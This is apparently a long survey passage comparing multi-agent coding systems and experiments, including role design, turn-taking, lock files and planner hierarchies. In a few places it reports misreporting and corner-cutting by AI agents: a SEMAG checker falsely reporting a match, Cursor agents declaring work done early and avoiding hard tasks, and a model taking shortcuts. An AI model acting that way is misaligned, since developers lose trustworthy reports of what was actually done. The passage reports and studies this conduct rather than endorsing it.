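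### What remains hand-written in AgentVerse, HALO and SEMAG

AgentVerse is an earlier system with model-written roles, in which one central agent recruits the team. In *HALO*, Hou, Tang and Wang (2025) classify its roles as generated but its structure as fixed, so a developer still decides how the agents are organised. In their own test with GPT-4o, AgentVerse solved 75.2% of HumanEval problems.

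HALO, the system that Hou and colleagues built, leaves more to the model:

1. Four agents rewrite the user's request as a more detailed prompt.
2. A planner produces one subtask at a time, taking into account the results of earlier ones.
3. A role-design agent creates specialists for the subtask and writes their prompts.
4. A search procedure tries out different sequences of specialists. One agent judges whether each output completes the subtask, and another gives it a score between 0 and 1.

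The search has to balance agents that have done well against agents it has hardly tried. It picks the one with the highest value of

v/n + α · √(log N / n),

where v is the agent's score, n is how often the search has used it, N is how often the search has visited the step before it, and α sets the taste for exploration. The second term shrinks as an agent gets more use, so a rarely used agent gets a chance even if its first result was poor.

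HALO solved 95.2% of HumanEval, while a single GPT-4o agent solved 69.1%. Most of that 26-point gap probably doesn't come from the roles. HALO was the only system in the comparison that could run code. The single-agent score was also very low, given that Peng and colleagues got 91.5% from GPT-4o just by giving it the problems. HALO's lead over their score is about 4 points, or six problems. Without its planner, HALO scored 83.8%, which is below Peng and colleagues' 91.5% even though it still included the role-design agent. Hou and colleagues never tested HALO without role design, and they give no token counts.

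People wrote the prompts for HALO's planner, role designer, judge, scorer and four request-rewriting agents. A developer who adopts the system gets these prompts ready-made, so they don't have to write the specialists themselves. Anyone who wants different specialists has to edit the prompt that produces them, which is less direct than editing the specialists.

SEMAG creates no roles, even though its full title calls it "self-evolutionary". Peng and colleagues print 15 agent prompts, all written in advance. SEMAG varies how many of these agents it uses on each problem. It first asks for a direct solution. If that fails the sample tests, it adds a planner and a plan checker, then a group of debugging agents, and finally several agents that debate a new approach. With GPT-4o, 148 of the 164 HumanEval problems needed only the direct attempt. SEMAG solved 162 problems (98.8%), about twelve more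 than GPT-4o alone.

SEMAG's gain is larger than MetaGen's over its best single-agent baseline, and SEMAG used fixed prompts. The two systems ran on different models, so the comparison does not prove that fixed roles are better, but it suggests that deciding when to bring in more agents matters at least as much as writing new roles for them.

SEMAG can also choose its own underlying model. Its agents search the web for recent comparisons and draw up a shortlist. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o alone solved 24.6% and SEMAG on GPT-4o solved 38.0%. SEMAG on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of three models on the shortlist, solved 52.6%. Switching models added 14.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 13.4 points gained by using SEMAG with GPT-4o.

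An example in the SEMAG paper shows that an agent's job title doesn't guarantee that it does the job well. The task was to undo a cipher that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet. The plan checker worked out "jklmn" where the expected answer was "fghij", and reported that the two matched. The coder still wrote a correct function, which moves each letter five places back. The function failed its test, perhaps because the test also called the encoding function, which was missing from the coder's program. Another agent blamed the formula and recommended moving each letter 21 places forward, which gives the same result in a 26-letter alphabet. A model that writes its own role prompts could easily produce a similarly unreliable "verifier", whose name could falsely reassure a developer reading the logs.

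The systems differ in how much of the team a developer still has to specify:

| System | Decided at run time | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | Links between agents | Roles and the starting chain |
| AgentVerse | Roles | How the team fits together |
| MetaGen | Extra roles, their prompts and optional links | The three-agent chain, the format of a role, banned words |
| HALO | Subtasks, specialists, their prompts and order | Prompts for the planner, role designer, judge, scorer and request rewriters |
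| SEMAG | How many stages to use; optionally the model | All 15 prompts and the order of the stages |

### Lead agents in Claude Code

Developers can already use a similar product. Anthropic's guide *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes "agent teams", an experimental feature of its coding tool that is off by default. One Claude session acts as the lead. It decides how many teammates to start unless the user gives a number. It then creates the tasks and combines the results. Each teammate is a separate session with its own memory and can message the others directly.

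The user often does part of the role design. In Anthropic's sample request, a person planning a command-line tool asks for three teammates, one for user experience, one for technical architecture and one to play devil's advocate. A developer can also write a role once, such as a security reviewer, and have the lead reuse it in later teams. The lead can also start teammates that nobody asked for. With the feature on, any helper the lead gives a name normally becomes a teammate, and the tool doesn't ask the user to confirm.

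Claude Code also has "dynamic workflows", which Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares with agent teams. For jobs such as converting 500 files, Claude can write a script that runs many helpers and checks their findings against one another. The script contains the plan, so a lead agent doesn't have to decide what to do next at every turn.

Anthropic warns, without giving figures, that agent teams use "significantly more tokens" than one session. It recommends a single session or simpler helpers for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. Those cases make up a good deal of ordinary programming. The nearest measurements come from Lyu and colleagues, who found that helpers in Codex, a competing product, brought small gains at roughly three times the cost.

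In *Claude Code Swarms*, the developer Osmani reports from experience that agent teams only work when the tasks have a clear scope. A request to build an app wastes tokens, while a request for five well-defined endpoints (addresses that other programs use to call a service) that follow a specification gives good results. A developer can write the second request only after much of the design work is done.

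## Letting agents choose their own roles in turn

In MetaGen and HALO, one model invents roles for other agents to fill, but agents can also choose their own. In March 2026, a researcher published an experiment on this with about 20,810 configurations, eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Teams did best when the agents chose roles one after another and each could see the work already done. The researcher concludes that developers should give agents a goal, a protocol and a capable model, and stop assigning roles. The results don't support advice this broad, partly because the tasks were synthetic business problems and nobody ran any code against tests.

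### Four protocols and a small coding job

The experiment's four main protocols differ in who picks the roles and what each agent knows when it starts work:

| Protocol | Who picks the roles | What an agent sees | Model calls for N agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for the whole team | Its part of the coordinator's plan | N + 1 |
| Sequential | Each agent, when its turn comes | The finished work of all earlier agents | N, in order |
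| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 2N, in two rounds |
| Shared | Each agent, at the same moment | A record of earlier tasks | N, all at once |

In a hypothetical example, separate from the experiment, four agents have to write a program that reads a file of expenses and prints a total for each month. The job has four parts: reading the file, adding up the amounts, handling the user's commands, and testing.

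In the Shared setup, all four agents read the same request and choose their roles at the same time. Two write the file reader, since everything else depends on it, and the other two write tests. The team ends up with two file readers and two sets of tests, but no agent has written the rest of the program.

Under Sequential, the first agent also writes the file reader. The second sees that this part exists and writes code to add up the amounts it returns. The third writes the code that handles the commands. The fourth sees that there are no tests, so it writes some and discovers that the file reader treats refunds as spending.

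Broadcast lets the agents notice a clash before they start. But if two agents announce that they will write the file reader, both may then switch to adding up the amounts. Coordinator avoids duplicates because one agent hands out all four parts. However, the agents can't see each other's code, so the file reader might return "March" when the next function needs the number 3.

Duplicates are likely even if the agents have no favourite role. When four agents each pick one of four roles at random, the chance that they pick four different ones is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. With N agents and N roles, the average number of roles that at least one agent picks is

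N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N),

which comes to 2.7 roles out of 4, or 10.3 out of 16. Copies of one model with the same prompt may well do worse than this, since they tend to favour the same role.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a case in which two coding agents were working on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Both chose the same next step, a check for attributes whose names become identical after expansion, before either could see the other's attempt. One then posted a note to claim the work, but within 13 minutes the pair had built two features twice, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The claim could help only if the other agent reread the right note in time.

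### How the experiment scored quality

The business tasks had four levels of difficulty, from problems in a single field to "adversarial" ones. A language model graded the results on criteria such as completeness, and the researcher converted its grades into a quality score with a maximum of 1.

In a pilot, Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640 and Shared 0.503. In a later round, teams of 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 under Sequential and 0.767 under Coordinator, which is the 14% advantage the researcher emphasises.

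The differences are large and unlikely to be chance, but the scores come from a language model acting as judge. The researcher acknowledges that such judges may give longer answers higher scores, and wants people to rate a sample of 50 to 100 tasks. The judge also changed during the project, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so scores from different stages aren't comparable. On the three easier levels, teams running the small model GPT-4.1-mini scored between 0.95 and 0.99, which leaves little room to distinguish between good protocols. On the hardest level they scored 0.614.

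As with MegaAgent's 590-agent policy exercise, a high score for a written plan is weak evidence about code.

### What the 14% could be measuring

Sequential and Coordinator differ in two ways. Under Sequential, agents choose their own roles, and they also see finished work. Under Coordinator they do neither. The pilot scores show the problem if you arrange them by these two features:

| | Agents don't see the current team's finished work | Agents see it |
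|---|---|---|
| Agents choose roles | Shared: 0.503 | Sequential: 0.724 |
| One agent assigns roles | Coordinator: 0.640 | Not one of the four protocols |

Isolating the effect of role choice would require testing the missing combination, in which agents work in order and see earlier results but someone else assigns their roles. If that team scored as well as Sequential, role choice would have added nothing.

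The other cells suggest that seeing finished work matters more than choosing roles. Agents choose their own roles under both Shared and Sequential, yet Sequential scored 0.221 higher. In the left-hand column, teams that chose their own roles did worse than teams with a coordinator. If the two effects added up, the missing team, with both a coordinator and access to finished work, would score 0.861 and beat Sequential. That estimate is probably too high, because seeing earlier work helps partly by preventing duplicate roles, which a coordinator already does.

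An experiment on real code comes close to filling the gap. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to make different changes to the same code. For instance, one agent might be asked to make a list ignore case when sorting, and the other to make it sort in descending order. The researchers assigned these requests in advance, so the agents had no roles to choose. A run succeeded only if the final code passed the tests for both requests.

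Some pairs of requests were contradictory, which means that they called for clashing edits to the same lines, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Others were complementary, and the two pieces of code had to work together. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and the average for six set-ups that used open-weight models (models that anyone can download):

| How the two agents worked | Opus 4.8: contradictory | Opus 4.8: complementary | Open-weight: contradictory | Open-weight: complementary |
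|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| At once, announcing intended changes | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| One after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Under an orchestrator that delegates both requests | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |

Agents that worked in turn succeeded more than three times as often on contradictory requests as agents that worked at the same time, and cost about the same. Showing an agent the other's finished code helped much more than telling it what changes the other intended to make. This fits the researcher's argument in the March experiment that announcements are less useful because agents may change their plans.

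With the open-weight models, agents that worked in turn also beat the orchestrator by 12 to 14 percentage points, even though they chose nothing. The 14% gap between Sequential and Coordinator is therefore poor evidence that role choice helped in the business tasks. Role choice may still have mattered there, since this comparison used pairs of agents rather than teams of 16 and found no such gap with Opus 4.8.

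Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, always let agents choose their own tasks and varied what the agents could see. On ten long tasks in a command-line environment, two agents that could see what the other was working on finished 1.54 times as fast as a single agent with GPT-6 Astra, and 2.02 times as fast with Claude Opus 5.5. When this information was hidden, two agents were slower than one, at 0.87 and 0.82 times the single agent's speed. The two agents tended to claim overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it.

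### Free roles against fixed roles

The March experiment does contain a closer test of role choice. Teams of eight agents worked under the same free-form protocol, either with fixed roles or with roles they chose themselves:

| Model | Fixed roles | Free roles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 | +3.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 | −9.6% |

For Claude, free choice of roles raised the score by 0.02 points. That is about one standard deviation of the GPT-4.1-mini scores on the hardest tasks, so it could be noise. It is also much smaller than the 0.108-point gap between Sequential and Coordinator, though the team sizes differed.

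The researcher thinks these results show a capability threshold, above which models do better when they choose their own roles and below which they need fixed ones. To cross it, a model supposedly must be able to judge its own competence, reason through several steps, and follow the protocol precisely.

Weaker models are plausibly worse at dividing up work, but results from two models aren't enough to locate a threshold. Claude and GLM-5 differ in many ways, and any of them could explain why one gained and the other lost. The ranking of models also changes with the task. In 16-agent Sequential teams, Claude scored 0.875 on the second-hardest level, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 and GLM-5 scored 0.800. On the hardest level, DeepSeek came first with 0.629, ahead of Claude's 0.594 and GLM-5's 0.579, although its lead over Claude was not statistically significant.

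The researcher reports that Sequential beat Coordinator across three models, and the round that compared these protocols used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM-5. If those are the three, GLM-5 did better under Sequential even though it did worse when it chose its own roles. The obvious explanation is that the benefit of seeing earlier work outweighed any harm from choosing roles.

If the threshold exists, it limits how much effort developers can save by letting agents choose their own roles. A developer who moves a team to a cheaper model might have to write the roles after all, and would need to run the team with written roles and with self-chosen ones to find out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both now have more capable successors, which may be better at choosing roles, but that needs testing too.

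### Agents that decline to work

An agent in the Sequential protocol can also abstain if, after reading the task and the work so far, it decides that it has nothing useful to add. On the expenses program, a fifth agent might see working code with tests and leave it alone. This would be useful in programming, where an agent that always contributes may add features nobody requested.

Claude abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. The researcher treats this as a sign that Claude is better at judging its own competence. But the paper also reports that models below the threshold abstain too often and leave parts of the task undone, which doesn't fit GLM-5's low rate. An abstention rate means little unless you know whether the agents were right to abstain. For code, you could check this by running the tests with and without the contribution of an agent that wanted to abstain.

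The paper links voluntary abstention to higher quality, with scores of 0.875 against 0.767. These are the overall scores for the Sequential and Coordinator protocols, which also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. The paper is also inconsistent about how many agents abstained by choice. In one run, 60 agents did not contribute, and the paper gives the number who withdrew voluntarily as 38 in the text but as 38% in a figure, which would be about 23.

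An agent that abstains still uses a model call, because it has to read the task and the earlier work before deciding. The saving comes from the text it doesn't write, which later agents then don't have to read.

### Are 5,006 role names 5,006 roles?

Teams of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names during the experiment. The researcher takes this as evidence that agents invent a new specialism for each task instead of settling into fixed roles.

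However, an agent can easily invent a new name for an existing role. "Input validation engineer", "data validation specialist" and "file format checker" could all describe the agent that checks the expenses file. MetaGen's novelty score might filter out two of the three as near-copies. Team size barely affected the number of names, since teams of 64 agents produced 5,010. If larger teams had found more kinds of work, you might expect a bigger difference.

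The agents' behaviour would be better evidence than their titles. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) classifies behaviour in groups of agents without assigned roles. The March experiment has one measure of behaviour, the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. It averaged 1.22 on the easiest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, and the researcher reads this as a team building more structure when it needs to. But the average was lowest, at 1.06, on the second difficulty level, so chain length didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

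*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents specialise without being told to. It removed the role instructions from teams solving maths problems but kept the same agents, order of turns and budget. The agent that had been the planner then stopped planning and solved the problem itself, like the other agents. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 85%.

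These agents weren't told to choose a role, and the new prompt asked each for its current best answer, which must have encouraged this behaviour. The models were also different from those in the March experiment. Agents may still be able to choose roles, but the result suggests that a developer has to ask them to. The same study found that roles made agents specialise but didn't improve the first answer, so even thousands of real specialisms in a team wouldn't be evidence that its work was better.

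### Waiting for a turn

Sequential uses one fewer model call than Coordinator, but it takes longer because the agents can't work at the same time. If every call takes a minute, Sequential needs 16 minutes for 16 agents and more than four hours for 256. Coordinator needs about two minutes, one for the plan and one for the work. Under Sequential, each agent also has more to read than the one before it, which increases token use.

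The researcher proposes running agents in batches of K, which reduces the number of steps for N agents from N to N/K. Sixteen agents in batches of four would take four minutes. But the agents in a batch choose their roles at the same time, which brings back some of the duplication that taking turns was meant to prevent. The researcher had not yet tested this version.

A small team may avoid most of the waiting. Going from 64 to 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much and brought no measurable gain in quality, so there was no reason to accept the longest queues. For a coding team of four or five agents, the delay could be acceptable if they make fewer conflicting changes.

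Mediratta and colleagues found other weaknesses in taking turns on code. Reversing the order for the open-weight models lowered success on contradictory requests from 60% to 46%. Later agents can also damage earlier work. On contradictory requests, the second agent overwrote much of the first agent's code in 23% of hand-offs. Both requests passed in 26% of the sequential runs with such overwriting and 55% of those without it.

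Giving both agents a second turn didn't fix this. With Opus 4.8, success on contradictory requests went from 54% to 50%, while the cost rose from 1.18 to 1.88 times that of a single agent. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the share of hand-offs with overwriting, from 15% to 30%. Agents often treated another agent's labelled edits as failed attempts at their own request and replaced them. Without the labels, they were more likely to accept the same code as part of the program and build on it.

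### Coding teams that divide their own work

Nobody appears to have repeated the March experiment on code, with agents choosing roles in turn and tests checking the result. The closest studies let agents choose tasks instead of roles, usually at the same time.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams in which the researchers assigned subtasks with teams in which the agents claimed them and exchanged messages about who would do what. Each team had up to five agents and 20 small programming subtasks, each with its own test file. Teams with assigned work had a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent, while teams that divided their own work were slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. The median number of failed tests along the way was 4 when the work was assigned and 19 when the agents divided it themselves.

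Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models, had gained slightly from free roles on the business tasks. Here, all three models did worse when agents chose their own work. This is a reason for caution about letting agents choose simultaneously on code, but it doesn't count against Sequential, because the agents didn't take turns.

A later study by some of the same researchers is more favourable. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) tested teams of five on debugging, extending a Python library and analysing data. Teams of equals that divided the work themselves averaged 74%, teams with a leader who assigned it averaged 70%, and MetaGPT, with its five fixed job titles, averaged 34%. On debugging alone, the scores were 100%, 90% and 32%.

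The gap between equals and leaders is no larger than the standard errors of about 4 to 5 points, so it may not be real. The gap with MetaGPT is far too large to dismiss as noise, but MetaGPT also imposes a fixed order of work and a set of documents that a debugging job may not need. Its poor result is stronger evidence against using one company structure for every task than against assigning roles.

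A mixed design had the highest average, 80%. Its agents kept a shared plan of the tasks and what each depended on. Any agent could propose new tasks or claim one that was ready, while a lead agent controlled changes that affected the whole team.

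## Letting agents claim tasks in a shared codebase

Early in 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, each let a team of equal agents choose their own tasks on a large program. Anthropic's agents needed no coordinator to build a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions that a processor can run. Cursor's agents set out to build a web browser, but they got in one another's way until the company gave them a hierarchy.

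### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes the Anthropic project, which he ran and wrote up in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 shared one repository, the store of a project's files and their history, under the version-control program git. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and repeated this loop:

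1. A script starts a new Claude session. The agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so it begins by finding its way around the project and its notes.
2. It picks a task, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.
3. It claims the task by adding a text file to a folder named current_tasks. The file parse_if_statement.txt, for example, reserves the work on reading "if" statements.
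4. It does the work.
5. It fetches the other agents' latest changes, merges them with its own and sends the result to the shared repository.
6. It removes its lock file, and the script starts a new session.

If two agents pick the same task, each adds the same lock file to its own copy of the codebase. Git accepts the first push and rejects the second as out of date. The second agent then has to fetch the latest version, where it finds that the task is taken and chooses another.

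Git therefore checks every claim automatically, whereas the two agents working on libexpat had to rely on notes. But a lock only reserves the name of a task, so agents with different tasks can still change the same lines. This causes a merge conflict, which Git can't resolve by itself. Carlini reports that conflicts were frequent and that Claude could resolve them. His agents had no way to communicate other than through Git.

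The team's work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. It produced a compiler with 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler still had substantial defects. Linux needs some 16-bit code to start up on x86 processors, and that code must fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC, an established compiler, for this step. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, had bugs. Even with every optimisation switched on, it generated less efficient code than GCC does with optimisation off. It also failed to build some projects. Carlini tried hard to fix several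 of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking parts that had worked.

### When every agent hits the same bug

At first, each agent could work on a different failing test, because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests. Once 99% passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

With the Linux kernel, all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Lock files couldn't help, because there was in effect only one task to claim.

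Carlini got the agents making progress again by writing a new test that used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it didn't, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the search. With 1,000 suspect files and one bad one, halving the selection each time would find the bad file in about ten steps. Agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, so the project later needed a way to find those too.

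The agents could choose between tasks, but a person had to notice that they had run out of separate ones and create more.

### What the human prepared

Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' surroundings instead of the compiler's code:

| Difficulty | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Agents needed a goal | A specification: no outside dependencies, compatible with GCC, able to build Linux, with some of the internal design |
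| Agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were poor | High-quality compiler test suites, checks and build scripts for open-source programs, and new tests for mistakes he noticed |
| New features broke old ones | Automatic checks to stop changes that broke working code |
| Each session started without memory | Instructions to keep detailed notes and progress files |
| Long test reports filled the model's input | A few lines of output, with the details in searchable log files |
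| Agents spent hours running tests | A fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample, different for each agent |
| All agents hit the same kernel bug | The comparison with GCC |

He also wrote the loop, the locking procedure and the prompt. The agents chose their own tasks, but he gave some of them special roles. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler itself faster and one worked on the efficiency of the programs it produced. Another criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the code, and another wrote documentation.

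The $20,000 covers only the use of the model, and Carlini doesn't report how many hours he spent. His agents could also check their work against GCC and its tests, which programmers had built up over decades. Most new programs have no finished equivalent to check against.

### Twenty agents and one shared file

Cursor's first team also had equal agents and no coordinator. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin explains that each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent was supposed to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or didn't release it, some failed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

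A simple model shows how one lock can do this. Suppose an agent spends w minutes on each task without the lock and h minutes holding it. A single agent finishes a task every w + h minutes. In a team, only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the whole team finishes at most one task every h minutes. However many agents it has, its speed relative to a single agent can't exceed

(w + h) / h.

If the limit is 2, agents hold the lock for half of each cycle. If it is 3, they hold it for a third. Twenty agents could work at full speed only if each held the lock for no more than a twentieth of the time. The compiler agents avoided this queue because each lock covered only one task, so all sixteen agents could hold locks at once.

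Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, a method from databases. Agents could read the file freely, but an agent's write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. No agent had to wait for a lock or remember to release one. Git similarly rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so the compiler project combined locking with optimistic concurrency control.

The database company Chroma points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that a database can rerun a failed operation in milliseconds, while an agent may have to repeat minutes of reasoning that somebody has paid for. Rejecting an agent's claim to a task before it starts work therefore wastes much less time and money than rejecting its finished code.

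The new method was more robust, but Cursor's agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for making the whole browser work. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, though Cursor didn't test other explanations, such as a poor list of tasks.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next design separated planning from coding. In February 2026, Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, described this version and the ones that replaced it:

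| Design | Who chose the work | Why Cursor changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | Each agent | Waiting, confusion and avoidance of hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner made a plan, and the executor gave out tasks | The slowest worker delayed everyone, and the plan couldn't adapt |
| Executor and workers | The executor planned and gave out tasks as it went | One agent had too many jobs |
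| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner, for its own part of the project | Cursor kept this design |

The judge decided after each round whether the team should continue. Cursor dropped the judge when the executor began to work continuously, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. But the executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the job was done. It sometimes stopped at random, wrote code itself or declared the work complete too early.

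In Cursor's final design, a root planner oversees the whole project and writes tasks but no code. It can create subplanners for parts of the project, and these can create subplanners of their own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a note with its results and concerns to the planner that requested the task. Cursor also removed an "integrator" that had checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for one agent.

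This team still largely organises itself. Cursor fixes the two roles and who reports to whom, but planners decide during the run how many subplanners to create and how to divide the work. The structure resembles the tree of Mothers and Children in Self-Organized Agents, except that Cursor's planners never write code. Cursor's experience is therefore evidence against having equal agents share one list, not against self-organisation in general.

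The browser system ran for a week, produced over a million lines of code and reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. In an interview that the developer Willison published, Cursor said that up to about 2,000 agents worked at once. The company never intended anyone to use the browser. Lin calls the code "almost entirely runnable" without human help, a much lower standard than building Linux.

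Cursor also accepted some broken code on purpose. When it required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the system because many agents tried to fix it at once and interfered with one another's changes. The compiler agents had likewise all tried to fix the kernel bug at once. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

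Nobody intervened during the week, but people had revised the instructions between runs. When asked to implement the web's specifications, agents worked on obscure features that few sites use. The architecture of the first simple browser couldn't be extended to support a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original specification. Later instructions listed forbidden libraries and set time limits so that agents would take speed into account. Planners produced noticeably more ambitious plans when asked for "20-100 tasks" instead of "many tasks".

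### The same swarm, rebuilt

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old system with a new version. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that both had to rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. Hidden tests checked the answers to millions of database queries. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85% with four combinations of models, while the old one scored between 11% and 77%. Cursor had to pause one of the old system's runs less than two hours in. All four of the new system's runs eventually passed every test.

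In the paused run, which used the model Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Planners in the old system also had no information about each other and duplicated work, so the program ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries. With another mix of models, both systems passed all the tests, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908.

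Separating planners from workers had clearly not been enough. Cursor now told planners to settle design questions themselves, record their decisions in shared documents, and never let two branches of the tree decide the same question. Workers could flag files that had grown too large for another agent to split. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves.

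The comparison is stronger evidence than a single success story because the new version outperformed the old one with every combination of models. However, Cursor changed many things at once, so the result doesn't show which changes helped. Both versions were also hierarchies, so the comparison doesn't show how equal agents would have done on SQLite.

### Why the equal teams fared differently

Team size can't explain much of the difference, since Anthropic had 16 agents and Cursor's stalled team had 20. It isn't certain that the compiler agents were more efficient, because Carlini doesn't compare their speed with that of one agent. They too might have done the work of far fewer than 16.

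The compiler agents had a better lock, but the kind of work probably mattered more. With hundreds of independent tests, an agent that picks the easiest failing one still makes progress, so a preference for small, safe steps does little harm. A browser has many parts that must work together, and Lin mentions no comparable set of tests for it. The kernel episode is the best evidence that the kind of work mattered, because the same agents with the same locks got stuck as soon as the work could no longer be split into separate tasks.

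Good tests from outside the team also helped. *building sqlite with a small swarm* (Kyars, 2026) describes a hobby project in which Claude, Codex and Gemini agents wrote a database engine in three days. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI agents build SQLite-like engine, highlighting coordination challenges*, the engine passed 282 tests that the agents had written but failed SQLite's official ones. More than half of the commits were for managing tasks and locks. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that claiming tasks can take a lot of effort and that passing a team's own tests may prove little.

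The models also differed. Carlini found that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Lin preferred GPT-5.2 for long jobs and found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Nobody tested Opus 4.6 with Cursor's shared file or GPT-5.2 on the compiler.

Some of the compiler's success may have come from using fresh sessions rather than from teamwork. Its loop started a new session for each task, and Lyu and colleagues found that fresh sessions helped even a single agent. On three hard programming tasks, a chain of new sessions made faster early progress than one long conversation, which tended to keep reworking the same code. Running one agent in the same loop, with the same tests, would have been a useful comparison for both projects.

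### Controlled tests of joint coding

Better-controlled experiments have been smaller, and most used two agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add one feature to the same code. They worked on separate copies and could message each other, and a task counted as solved only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. The researchers assigned the features, but the agents were free to divide the work differently.

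With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs solved about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent given both features. Averaged over all five models, the loss was about 30%. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Part of that decline may occur because more features have to work, if each extra agent adds one. A success rate of 68.6% for two independent features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates were lower than this, so larger teams probably also had more trouble coordinating.

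Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly increase success. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. But one pair carefully agreed on who would edit which lines without ever discussing the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, the main cause was that an agent received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.

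Later results show a smaller loss. In May 2026, the benchmark's site (CooperBench, 2026) reported that pairs sharing code through git solved 51% of tasks, a single agent solved 56%, and teams with a lead agent and a shared task list solved 61%. These scores are probably too low, because Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken. On the other 469, the pairs solved 59% and the best published team with a lead solved 74%, so a lead agent still helped, as it had in Cursor's browser project.

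Mediratta and colleagues, whose agents did much better working in turn than at the same time, also examined whether good tests would solve the problem. On clashing requests, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent handling both requests succeeded 62% of the time without the benchmark's tests and 98% with them. When two agents worked separately, giving each the tests for its own request raised the success rate from 16% to only 38%.

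The reason is that two correct pieces of code may not fit together. In 58% of the parallel failures on these requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no merge of the two passed both sets. Where the requests were meant to complement each other, 53% of failures involved code that merged cleanly but had mismatched names, function inputs or data formats. Another benchmark, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), focuses on such failures, in which git reports no conflict. A team that divides its own work therefore needs tests of the combined program. The compiler agents had these tests, but a list of claimed tasks doesn't provide them.

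Overlapping work is already common in practice. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites 33,596 changes that coding agents had submitted for approval, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. In a sample of pairs of changes that were open at the same time, 20% conflicted when both came from the same agent product and 42% when they came from different ones. The gap may be due to chance or to the mix of projects, but even the lower rate is high enough to justify checking for conflicts before agents finish their work.

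### Coordination through what agents leave behind

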